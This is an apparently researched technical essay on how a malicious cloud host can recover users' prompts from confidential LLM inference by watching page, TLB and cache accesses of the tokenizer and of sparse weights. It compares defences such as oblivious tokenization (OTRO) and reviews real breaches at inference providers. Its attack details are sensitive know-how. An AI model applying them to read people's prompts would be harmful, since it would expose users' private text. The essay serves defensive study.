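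11,008 × 2 × 32 = 704,512 pages, or about 2.7 GiB

| Data to protect | Size | 4 KiB pages | 2 MiB pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 vocabulary entries | 8.5 MiB | 2,175 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7b, monitored matrix in one layer | 86 MiB | 22,016 | 43 |
| Llama-2-7b, monitored matrix in all layers | 2.7 GiB | 704,512 | 1,376 |
| *Capacity of the Xeon's main TLB* | | *2,048* | *1,024* |

The figures for 2 MiB pages assume that the data lie together in memory and start at a page boundary.

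The vocabulary takes up only 127 more pages than the TLB can hold, but the real shortfall is larger because the tokenizer's code and working data need places in the TLB too. Some of the TLB's eight-place groups would also fill up before others.

A more compact table could fit for some models. Entries in llama.cpp average about 70 bytes, while Lee and colleagues store theirs in 16. Their table also includes the rules for merging fragments, which many tokenizers look up separately. Packed without gaps at 16 bytes each, Llama 3.1's roughly 408,000 tokens and rules would fill about 1,600 pages and might just fit, but Gemma 3's 777,000 would fill about 3,000 pages and would not.

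With 4 KiB pages, the full set of weights would need 344 times as many entries as the TLB has, and even one layer would need almost 11 times as many.

Larger pages, which TDX supports but SGX does not, seem to solve this. The full set of weights would still need 1,376 places when only 1,024 are available, but the model runs one layer at a time, and the 43 pages of a single layer would fit.

But the guest cannot rely on large pages. Hornetz and colleagues point out that the TDX Module lets the host split a 2 MiB page into 4 KiB pages. A TLB entry can cover only memory that both the guest's and the host's page tables treat as a single block, so after a split each layer would again need 22,016 TLB entries.

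TLBlur would be slow if it tracked all of a guest's memory, because its search for recently used pages takes about 250,000 processor cycles for every 8,192 pages tracked. A guest with 8 GB of memory has about two million pages, so each search would take about 64 million cycles, or roughly 20 milliseconds at 3 GHz. Tracking only the tokenizer's pages would avoid this delay, but the first use of each page would remain visible. This would expose words in a prompt that have not come up recently, such as names and diagnoses.

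### The caches

Neither Heisenberg nor TLBlur addresses cache attacks. This matters for a tokenizer because the attack on TDX relied on caches as well as pages.

Preloading would hide the page accesses, including the ones that marked where each lookup began and ended, but not which cache lines the tokenizer used. Nobody has tested whether a host could still recover prompts from a TDX guest by watching those cache lines, but researchers have recovered text from unprotected models by watching caches alone.

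The attack on models that skip weights did not use caches, so preloading would stop the published version if the pages fitted. A version that used caches might still work.

On current processors, the cache cannot hold both a line of guest memory and the result of the host's attempt to read the same location, so one displaces the other and the host can measure the effect. Hornetz and colleagues propose a hardware fix in which the processor would either label each line with its encryption key to keep the two apart, or make every such attempt by the host look like a cache miss. This would block two of their three cache techniques, but not older attacks that compete with the guest for cache space, which also work on TDX.

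### Lookups that look alike

A developer can change the tokenizer so that its memory accesses do not depend on the text, instead of hiding those accesses from the host. This needs no cooperation from the host or the processor maker. It can also protect against both page-table and cache attacks, because neither the pages nor the cache lines it uses vary with the text.

The simplest method is to read the whole table for every lookup. For Llama 3.2, each lookup would read 8.5 MiB, which takes nearly a millisecond at 10 GB per second. A tokenizer may need about 15 lookups per token, so tokenizing a 2,000-token prompt would take almost half a minute.

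Oblivious RAM, which Autarky and Klotski use for enclaves, does not require reading every item. In a tree-based design, each item is stored somewhere on a path from the root of a tree to one of its leaves. To access an item, the program reads the whole path, then assigns the item to a new random path. It must also keep a record of where each item is and hide its lookups in that record too.

Hornetz and colleagues put Llama 3.2's vocabulary into an existing oblivious table of this general kind. A lookup took between 53 and 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, depending on the maximum token length. It still took only microseconds per token, so they considered the overhead acceptable for short prompts, where running the model takes far longer.

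The table reserves the same space for every token, so a few long tokens make all the entries larger. Llama 3.2's longest token is 128 bytes. A 32-byte limit would exclude 3,976 tokens, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia text. An 8-byte limit would exclude 10% of the tokens in the sample.

Lee and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about tree-based designs. On average, their own version made tokenization 19.3 times slower and tripled the time to the first token of the reply. The two studies measured different things. Hornetz and colleagues timed isolated lookups on a desktop processor, whereas Lee and colleagues timed complete requests, including the many lookups needed to merge fragments, with the model running on a fast GPU.

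The difference was greater when many users sent requests at once. A tree-based table changes with every lookup, so requests have to take turns. In Lee and colleagues' test with prompts of 4,000 words, a service using Hornetz and colleagues' design completed about 0.85 requests per second however many arrived, while an unprotected service completed up to 4.45.

### A tokenizer with several shuffled copies

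Lee and colleagues call their own design OTRO. It uses an older form of oblivious RAM, the square-root design, which stores the table in a secret shuffled order together with some dummy entries. Recently used entries go into a small area called the stash. Each lookup works like this:

- The program calculates the entry's position without reading memory.
- It reads the entire stash.
- If the entry is not in the stash, the program reads it from the shuffled table and adds it to the stash.
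- If the entry is already in the stash, the program reads an unused dummy from the table instead.

When a prompt contains the word "the" twice, the program first reads the word's entry from its shuffled position in the table. The second time, it finds the entry in the stash and reads a dummy from the table. The host sees two full reads of the stash and two reads from unrelated positions in the table, as it would for two different words.

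The program must reshuffle the table when the stash is full, or it would run out of dummies. This is the expensive part, as Lee and colleagues found when they compared designs using Llama 3.1's tokenizer:

| Design | Tokenization time compared with no protection |
|---|---|
| Square-root design, including reshuffling | 114.1× |
| Tree-based design | 19.3× |
| Square-root design, without reshuffling | 3.6× |

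OTRO reshuffles the tokenizer's tables in the background so that lookups don't have to wait. The program keeps several copies of the tables, each shuffled differently, and reshuffles the used copies while another answers lookups. This works because a tokenizer only reads its tables, so the copies always hold the same contents and never need to be synchronized.

A larger stash makes reshuffling less frequent. The usual size for Llama 3.1 would be 639 entries, which would last about 41 tokens at 15.5 lookups per token. Lee and colleagues used 16,000 entries, which last about 1,000 tokens.

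They also split long prompts into chunks. While the GPU processes one chunk, the CPU tokenizes the next and reshuffles used copies. With this overlap, Llama 3.1 needs 29 copies rather than 111 to handle its longest prompts without waiting.

Replacing the tables was not enough, because ordinary tokenizers contain other shortcuts that depend on the text. Lee and colleagues turned off a cache of recent merges, since the prompt determines whether the tokenizer finds a word there. They also turned off a setting that lets Llama 3.1 skip merging when a whole word is already a token.

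### Speed and memory

Lee and colleagues tested OTRO in a TDX guest with an H100 GPU, using prompts of 2,000 to 100,000 words. With the shortest prompts, OTRO took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as the unprotected service to produce the first token, except on the small Gemma-3-4B model, which they treat separately. The delay was still only about a quarter of a second. The gap narrowed as prompts grew longer, and at 100,000 words OTRO was 2.4% faster than the unprotected service with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 4.1% faster with Gemma-3-12B.

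OTRO was faster because it tokenized the prompt in chunks, while the unprotected service tokenized the whole prompt first. An unprotected service could also use chunks and would then probably be slightly faster than OTRO. The result still supports the main claim that protection adds little delay to long prompts. Lee and colleagues did not report results for one-sentence questions like those in the attack on TDX.

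The approach did not work as well for Gemma-3-4B, whose first token took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long even with prompts of more than 16,000 words. The CPU cannot reshuffle copies as fast as this model processes text. A faster GPU could cause the same problem for larger models.

In a test with many simultaneous requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests OTRO completed was within 2% of the unprotected service's total. Under lighter load, the first token took about 28% longer to arrive for the slowest 1% of requests with 4,000-word prompts. The copies took up 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, which is small for a server that runs a large model.

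OTRO also protects the step that turns token numbers back into text. The model produces tokens slowly enough that a tree-based table can keep up, so this step needs no extra copies. It takes up at most 68 MB and changes the time between tokens by less than 1%. All entries are the same size, so the host cannot tell long output tokens from short ones.

### What the host still learns

OTRO does not hide a prompt's length in bytes. Without padding, the number of lookups would also be visible, and it depends partly on the content because some words need more merges than others. OTRO therefore adds dummy lookups until the total reaches a multiple of 1,600. Lee and colleagues report that this adds up to 91.5 milliseconds per request. Their other results imply a much shorter delay, since a 2,000-word prompt needs about 35,000 lookups, far more than the padding can add, and the first token still appears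 after roughly 260 milliseconds.

To measure the remaining leak, they assumed that the attacker has a list of 20,000 prompts and knows that the user sent one of them. Identifying that prompt takes log₂ 20,000 bits, or about 14.3.

| What the host sees | Bits learned | Bits still unknown | Equivalent number of equally likely prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 8.75 | 5.54 | 47 |
| Length and exact number of lookups | 12.69 | 1.60 | 3 |
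| Length and rounded number of lookups (OTRO) | 8.76 | 5.53 | 46 |

Rounding removes almost everything that the lookups add. Length alone still narrows the candidates in this test, especially for prompts over 500 bytes, where an average of only about two remain. But a real attacker rarely has a list that includes the user's prompt. The length of an unknown message does not reveal its words, although it could show which of a few standard forms someone submitted.

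Another leak may matter more than Lee and colleagues suggest. OTRO protects the tables but not the small work area where the tokenizer merges the fragments of each word. They say that accesses to this area reveal at most each word's length and number of tokens, and they regard both as already known from the prompt's length. But the total length of "Can I take aspirin daily?" does not reveal that its words have 3, 1, 4, 7 and 5 letters, and that sequence rules out many sentences of the same length. A host might not be able to read the word lengths exactly, because the work area covers only a few cache lines. Lee and colleagues leave a fully oblivious merging step to future work.

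OTRO's security proof covers which memory locations the tables use, but not running time. The researchers did not repeat the TDX attack against the protected tokenizer. OTRO might also be weaker on AMD processors that let the host see when encrypted memory changes. In an earlier experiment, this leak reduced the protection of Signal's oblivious table.

### Keeping chosen pages in place

Hornetz and colleagues also propose letting a guest mark some pages as fixed, so that the host cannot make them inaccessible while the guest runs. Autarky gave SGX enclaves similar control over their own pages. Unlike preloading, fixing pages would not depend on the size of the TLB, so it could protect the weights as well as the vocabulary.

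Fixing pages would be particularly effective on TDX because the host cannot read the marks that the processor leaves in the page table for private memory. It would stop the published attack on models that skip weights, because that attack depends entirely on blocking pages. An attacker targeting the tokenizer could no longer observe pages but could still observe the caches.

Fixing pages in place would restrict the cloud operator, who could not move those pages or migrate the guest to another server while it was running. An 8.5 MiB vocabulary would need little fixed memory, but even one fixed page would prevent migration. Customers could choose whether to fix pages, since a guest that never migrates would lose nothing. The operator could still shut the guest down.

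Hornetz and colleagues did not build or test such an option.

### Monitoring from inside the guest

A program inside the guest could look for signs of an attack. Hornetz and colleagues suggest tracking the processor's performance counters, which record events such as cache misses, and raising an alarm when the counts are abnormal. Recent confidential virtual machines can give the guest its own counters for this purpose.

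This defence is reactive and has the same weaknesses as the reactive defences for SGX. The tokenizer attack needs only one tokenization of each prompt, so an alarm during an attack would probably come too late for the user who sent it.

Monitoring would be more useful against the attack's preparation. A monitor could easily detect the slow search for the vocabulary in memory and restart the tokenizer, which would force the host to begin again. The quicker version of the search would leave less time to react.

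The attack on models that skip weights is harder to catch because it slowed inference by at most 7.2%, and ordinary activity on a shared machine can also slow a program. In tests by Strackx and Piessens, unprotected FreeType ran 3.3% slower when other cores were compiling a large program.

The number of interruptions would be a clearer sign of an attack than speed. With 100 monitored neurons, Jo and colleagues caused about 108 page faults per token on ReluLLaMA-7B. Without an attack, a guest whose memory is already in place should cause very few. The host handles these faults, so the guest cannot count them directly, but the notification feature proposed for TDX would make that possible.

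### Secret layouts

Both attacks depend on knowing where data are in memory, so a developer could try to keep those locations secret. Jo and colleagues suggest shuffling the neurons' weights within the model file and encrypting the file. Encryption alone would not be enough, because every block stays in its original position on the disk and the host can watch the guest load it. For the tokenizer, Hornetz and colleagues consider a secret method of assigning words to places in the table.

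These measures add little overhead, but the layout stays the same from one request to the next. A host that can submit its own prompts can learn the layout by watching which pages the enclave accesses for each one. Even without sending prompts, it would see the same page accessed whenever the same word appeared. This resembles a simple substitution cipher, which codebreakers solve by counting how often each symbol appears.

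Lee and colleagues conclude that hiding the layout of a tokenizer's table "gives no real protection". That seems right for a host that can also use the service. Shuffling the table is a more reasonable precaution for a private service that accepts prompts from only one customer, which is the situation Jo and colleagues assume.

Jo and colleagues also list keeping the model's weights private as a defence, but they think attackers could often get around it.

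### Reading every weight

The surest way to prevent the leak from skipped weights is not to skip any. This also protects against cache observations, but it gives up the speed gained by skipping.

Oblivious RAM could in theory preserve some of that speed, and Jo and colleagues mention it as a more principled option with high overhead. A rough calculation suggests it would usually be pointless. A tree holding the 11,008 neurons of one Llama-2-7b layer has at least 13 levels, so the program would read at least 13 neurons' weights for each one it needed. With half the neurons active, it would read more than six times as much as a program that skipped nothing. OTRO's method suits weights no better, because 29 copies of 2.7 GiB would take up 78 GiB.

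The calculation is less clear for a very sparse model such as OPT-6.7b, where only about 1.5% of neurons are active for each token. Oblivious RAM might still read less than the whole matrix in that case, but nobody has built such a system.

Running the whole model on a GPU also removes the leak from the CPU's page accesses, without giving up speed. Jo and colleagues argue for CPUs on grounds of cost and efficiency, but a customer who needs confidentiality may accept a higher price. The tokenizer would still need protection.

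### Hiding the pattern or removing it

The principle behind the Heisenberg defence applies to inference. If what the host sees does not depend on the secret, the service can keep running without having to decide whether it is under attack. But the defence's mechanism does not work in current confidential virtual machines, because the guest cannot reload the TLB after an interruption, the weights are far too large to preload, and the caches stay exposed. Intel could remove the first obstacle with a notification feature and make preloading unnecessary with fixed pages, but neither change would protect the caches.

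Oblivious tokenization and reading weights in a fixed order follow the same principle without processor support. They are practical because inference programs are more regular than the word processors and image decoders on which earlier compiler defences failed. Most of a language model's computation already reads memory in a fixed order, and the exceptions are few enough that developers can rewrite them individually.

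## What chip makers and operators of deployed services say

A developer can remove the leak from a tokenizer without waiting for new hardware, and Intel and AMD both think the fix belongs in software. But at least one published design for an inference service relies on the hardware to protect against side channels. The leak could persist because chip makers and service designers each expect the other to fix it.

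### Intel and AMD

Intel responded to *TDXRay* in a security notice in April 2026. Intel attributed the attack to software whose memory accesses depend on secrets and to "architecturally permitted observation" of hardware that the host and guest share. By this account, TDX worked as designed. Intel wrote that software inside the TEE can mitigate this type of attack by following Intel's best practices for side-channel resistance. It announced no specific change to TDX but said such research informs its future responses.

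AMD checked whether the findings affected its processors and replied on 12 May that the techniques were known, documented and outside the published threat model for SEV-SNP. A threat model defines which attacks a design is and is not meant to stop. AMD advised developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on the secret, and to avoid secret-dependent accesses where appropriate. It saw no new vulnerability, but its list of affected products runs from the EPYC 7003 series to the 9005 series.

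Hornetz and colleagues object that excluding side channels from the threat model shifts the work of dealing with leaks to application developers, who have no practical, general-purpose tools for finding or fixing them. They offer their own software partly as a way to measure leaks. They regard oblivious data structures as a short-term solution and want chip makers to invest in better hardware.

The chip makers are right about the cause, because the processor cannot identify which of a program's memory accesses depend on a secret, while the program's developer can identify and change them. Lee and colleagues have since shown, with OTRO, that developers can apply this advice to a tokenizer with tolerable overhead.

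The researchers are right that the advice alone has not worked. Intel gave SGX developers similar advice in 2016, and ten years later a popular inference program still looked up words in an ordinary hash table. Intel's guidance on timing side channels, which Hornetz and colleagues cite, is for people who write cryptographic code. Few developers of inference software have that background, and most write for machines whose operating system they trust.

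Developers also can't apply some remedies themselves. Only Intel can let a guest refuse the page-blocking requests that the attack used. AMD's threat model defines what AMD promises, but users can't learn from it whether a host can read their prompts.

### Which services are running

Besides Intel, Hornetz and colleagues notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025, about five months before Intel's notice. Five of the nine authors list Google as an affiliation, so people there already knew about the work.

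These companies are at different stages. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as running such services in production. Microsoft rents out confidential virtual machines and GPUs on which customers can run their own models. OpenAI is still testing its service and, as Miller notes, has published a white paper. Anthropic has published a design with the security company Pattern Labs. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for an open alternative, describes that design as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation.

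Smaller companies sell confidential inference too. Cohere documents a service called Model Vault, and NEAR AI and Phala make TEEs their main selling point.

| Service | Stage | Who should be unable to read the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | In production | Apple, which also makes the chips |
| Google, Private AI Compute | In production | Google |
| Meta, Private Processing for WhatsApp | In production | Meta |
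| Microsoft Azure | Customers can rent the machines | Microsoft, as the cloud provider |
| Cohere, Model Vault | Offered to customers | The cloud provider's software and staff, and Cohere's staff |
| NEAR AI and Phala | In production | The operator and the owner of the machines |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs | Published design | The cloud provider and, optionally, the model's owner |

In the first three services, the same company controls the host and would have to fix the tokenizer. It has a commercial reason to fix the leak, because it wants users to believe that it cannot read their messages. But users can confirm the fix only if they can inspect the code.

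An outsider can check whether the tokenizer in NEAR AI's confidential service is oblivious, because NEAR AI publishes the service's code, dependencies and configuration. *OpenPcc* reports that Google's Private AI Compute is closed source, with no compiled program available for inspection. Outsiders cannot tell whether a closed service has quietly replaced its tokenizer. The essay on private AI clouds concludes that users cannot fully verify any such cloud today.

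### Side channels in the published designs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) assumes that an attacker may control every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE. In its threat model, the model's owner, the user and the cloud provider each treat the other two as possible attackers. A host that watches page accesses fits this threat model.

The white paper is less clear about who should stop such a host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list "protections against side-channel attacks" among the isolation measures that the cloud provider guarantees through hardware such as TDX and SEV-SNP, but they add that today's providers make only some of the guarantees the paper describes. Intel and AMD do not guarantee side-channel protection. The white paper also states that a TEE turns off debugging features, "making it impossible to monitor or alter execution",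 but Hornetz and colleagues monitored a TDX guest without using any debugging feature.

The white paper divides risks into two kinds. Systemic risks come from the components a service relies on, such as the processor, and introduced risks come from the service's own code and configuration. Pattern Labs and Anthropic class side channels as systemic risks, and say a service may treat some systemic risks as out of scope. Their main advice on systemic risks is to watch for newly disclosed vulnerabilities and patch promptly. For the most sensitive models, they cite a recommendation to employ experts to look for unknown flaws.

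Intel's reading places the flaw in the program, which would make a leaky tokenizer an introduced risk. A team that instead attributes the leak to the processor will wait for a patch that Intel has not announced, rather than review its own tokenizer. The white paper appeared in June 2025, five months before the researchers notified Anthropic, so it does not show the company's current view.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a variant in which only the accelerator can decrypt the user's data, and the CPU only passes on encrypted messages. This would prevent the host from learning the prompt by watching the CPU's page accesses. The text would still need to be tokenized, which the accelerator does slowly. The user's device might be a better place to do this, if it has the model's vocabulary.

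Cohere's *Security Model* is more direct. It says the design should withstand a malicious host operating system or hypervisor, as well as privileged insiders at the cloud provider and at Cohere, but it lists side-channel attacks as a risk that Cohere has not fully eliminated. Customers can account for that risk, for instance by keeping their most sensitive text out of prompts.

Each Model Vault customer gets dedicated machines. This prevents other customers from spying through shared caches, but it doesn't protect against the host. It might even make spying easier for the host, because fewer people's requests would overlap in its record. The effect would depend on how many of the customer's employees use the service at once.

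Meta's service processes WhatsApp users' messages on AMD's SEV-SNP with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. AMD says page observation is outside its threat model, so it does not claim to protect these messages against it, although no published experiment has recovered a prompt from an AMD guest.

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that broke the promised privacy, all of which Meta has patched. According to a summary of the audit, there were 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. In one, the attestation did not cover the tables that describe the machine's hardware, so a hostile hypervisor could have attached a fake device and copied the guest's memory, with no need to reconstruct prompts from page accesses.

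### Failures in live services

All the page-table attacks described so far took place in laboratories. Hornetz and colleagues state that theirs involved no production system and no real user's data. In 2026, attackers did steal prompts from live inference services, but they used simpler methods.

The broadest evidence comes from the security company Dragos. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that its researchers planted canary tokens (bait that raises an alarm when someone uses it) in two million prompts and found three breached providers. Each prompt held a unique web address and a set of fake Amazon cloud keys that opened only an empty account, according to the news summary *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). When someone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read.

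According to the Chinese edition of the same summary, all three providers learned of their breaches from the researchers. In one case, the thieves took every request the researchers sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys within hours. In the other two, some of the stolen requests were marked for "zero data retention", a setting under which the provider should not routinely store prompts after answering them.

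OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many inference providers. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announces that, in response to the findings, the company removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of the access points they and others offered, some as a precaution. It did not name the three providers.

Together AI, another provider, published an account of its own incident. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an AI coding agent put a password-like credential in a public code repository. An outsider used the credential to download stored samples of prompts to three models, then tested the secrets in them.

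Miller reports that one of the providers OpenRouter removed was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. However, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller argues that the TEE, used properly, should have stopped the attack.

Phala had already suffered a different kind of breach in June. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in Phala's management interface that let an attacker add a malicious start-up script to customers' confidential virtual machines. The script may have read secrets that the machines decrypted after starting.

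An attacker got inside an active trusted execution environment (TEE) at NEAR AI. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributes the breach to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served its models. On 8 November the attacker could have watched requests on one server as SGLang processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing does not protect against a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE.

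A leaky tokenizer is also a weakness in the software inside the environment, but it is much less damaging than the one at NEAR AI, where the attacker could run code next to the decrypted prompts and could have read them word for word.

Publishing the code did not prevent these problems. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying NEAR AI's and Phala's services. Volunteers had noticed months earlier that the control functions of NEAR AI's model server required no password, but they missed the two further steps the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a flaw that could have let the reseller Venice read the answers to encrypted requests. Reviewers who overlook a missing check on a key could just as easily overlook a table lookup that depends on the user's text.

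### Diverted connections

Attestation lets a user's software verify which code is running, but not on which machine. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarized research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack that exploits this gap. The user's software checks the certificate of a genuine TEE, but the attacker redirects the connection, so the software encrypts the prompt for a compromised machine instead.

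Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the certificate to the encrypted connection, and none prevented the diversion. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. SC Media mentions no theft of real messages.

An attacker who successfully diverts a prompt gets all of its exact text, rather than the reconstruction with errors that page accesses allow. An oblivious tokenizer would not prevent this, because the prompt never reaches the protected machine.

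### Physical attacks on memory

In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between the processor and its memory chips. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. Like HyperTheft, the attack relies on repeating ciphertexts. The researchers used these to recover the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations.

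An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a genuine TEE. The researchers used this against Phala's software, impersonated GPUs in NVIDIA's confidential mode, and obtained readable data from programs including front ends for language models. They notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025.

The researchers controlled page access with controlled-channel techniques and emptied the caches to make the protected program's data cross the memory connection while they were recording. Page control can therefore help an attacker even where the pages themselves reveal little.

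After WireTap, an earlier attack of the same kind as TEE.fail but on older memory, the operator Phala announced that it would stop using SGX and move to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. TEE.fail then worked against TDX as well. Phala told customers that their workloads remained secure and that they didn't need to do anything, and it proposed a scheme called Proof-of-Cloud to verify where a machine is. The scheme would exclude machines in an attacker's garage, but it would not stop a dishonest technician in an approved data centre, and customers use a TEE so that they don't have to trust such people.

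TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine as well as administrator rights on it. An attack through page accesses requires only control of the host's software, so an intruder could carry it out remotely and on many machines. Page-access attacks therefore matter most where the machines are physically secure but the hypervisor may be compromised.

### What an outsider could notice

The canary test detects people who use what they steal. Suppose a thief tries a share *q* of the keys in the prompts they read, choosing at random. After *n* prompts with canaries, the chance of at least one alarm is:

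1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

A thief who tries 1% of the keys has a 95% chance of raising an alarm after 300 prompts, but only about a 10% chance after ten. Someone who reads prompts for their contents and never tries a key raises no alarm. Canaries therefore work well against criminals who harvest credentials in bulk, but poorly against a host that wants to know what one company's lawyers are asking.

A canary would also catch page-table attacks less reliably than ordinary theft. A fake key or card number exposes a thief only if they try to use it with every character right, and a page-table attack may get some characters wrong.

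An alarm does not show how a prompt was read, or even whether anyone stole it. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found that its own security system had been extracting web addresses from prompts and visiting some of them. The affected requests included some marked for zero retention. MiniMax says it has turned this off for the affected requests and found no other disclosure to third parties.

Other outside checks would not detect a page-table attack. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry, re-verifies the attestations of TEE-based services every day. This can reveal that an operator has changed its code or stopped using a TEE. But a host can watch page accesses while the service runs the same code in the same TEE, so every attestation would remain valid.

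The host holds the records that would show unusual page-blocking. An honest operator could use them to catch an intruder or a rogue employee, but a dishonest one could delete them. The guest can detect secondary signs, but the clearest would appear only while the host was still locating the vocabulary in memory.

Operators have missed attacks that were much easier to notice. The intruder who altered Phala customers' machines in June was active for about a day, and Phala found out from a customer who reported something odd before the company's own monitoring did. A host that only watches the machines, rather than changing what they run, as that intruder did, would give customers much less to report.
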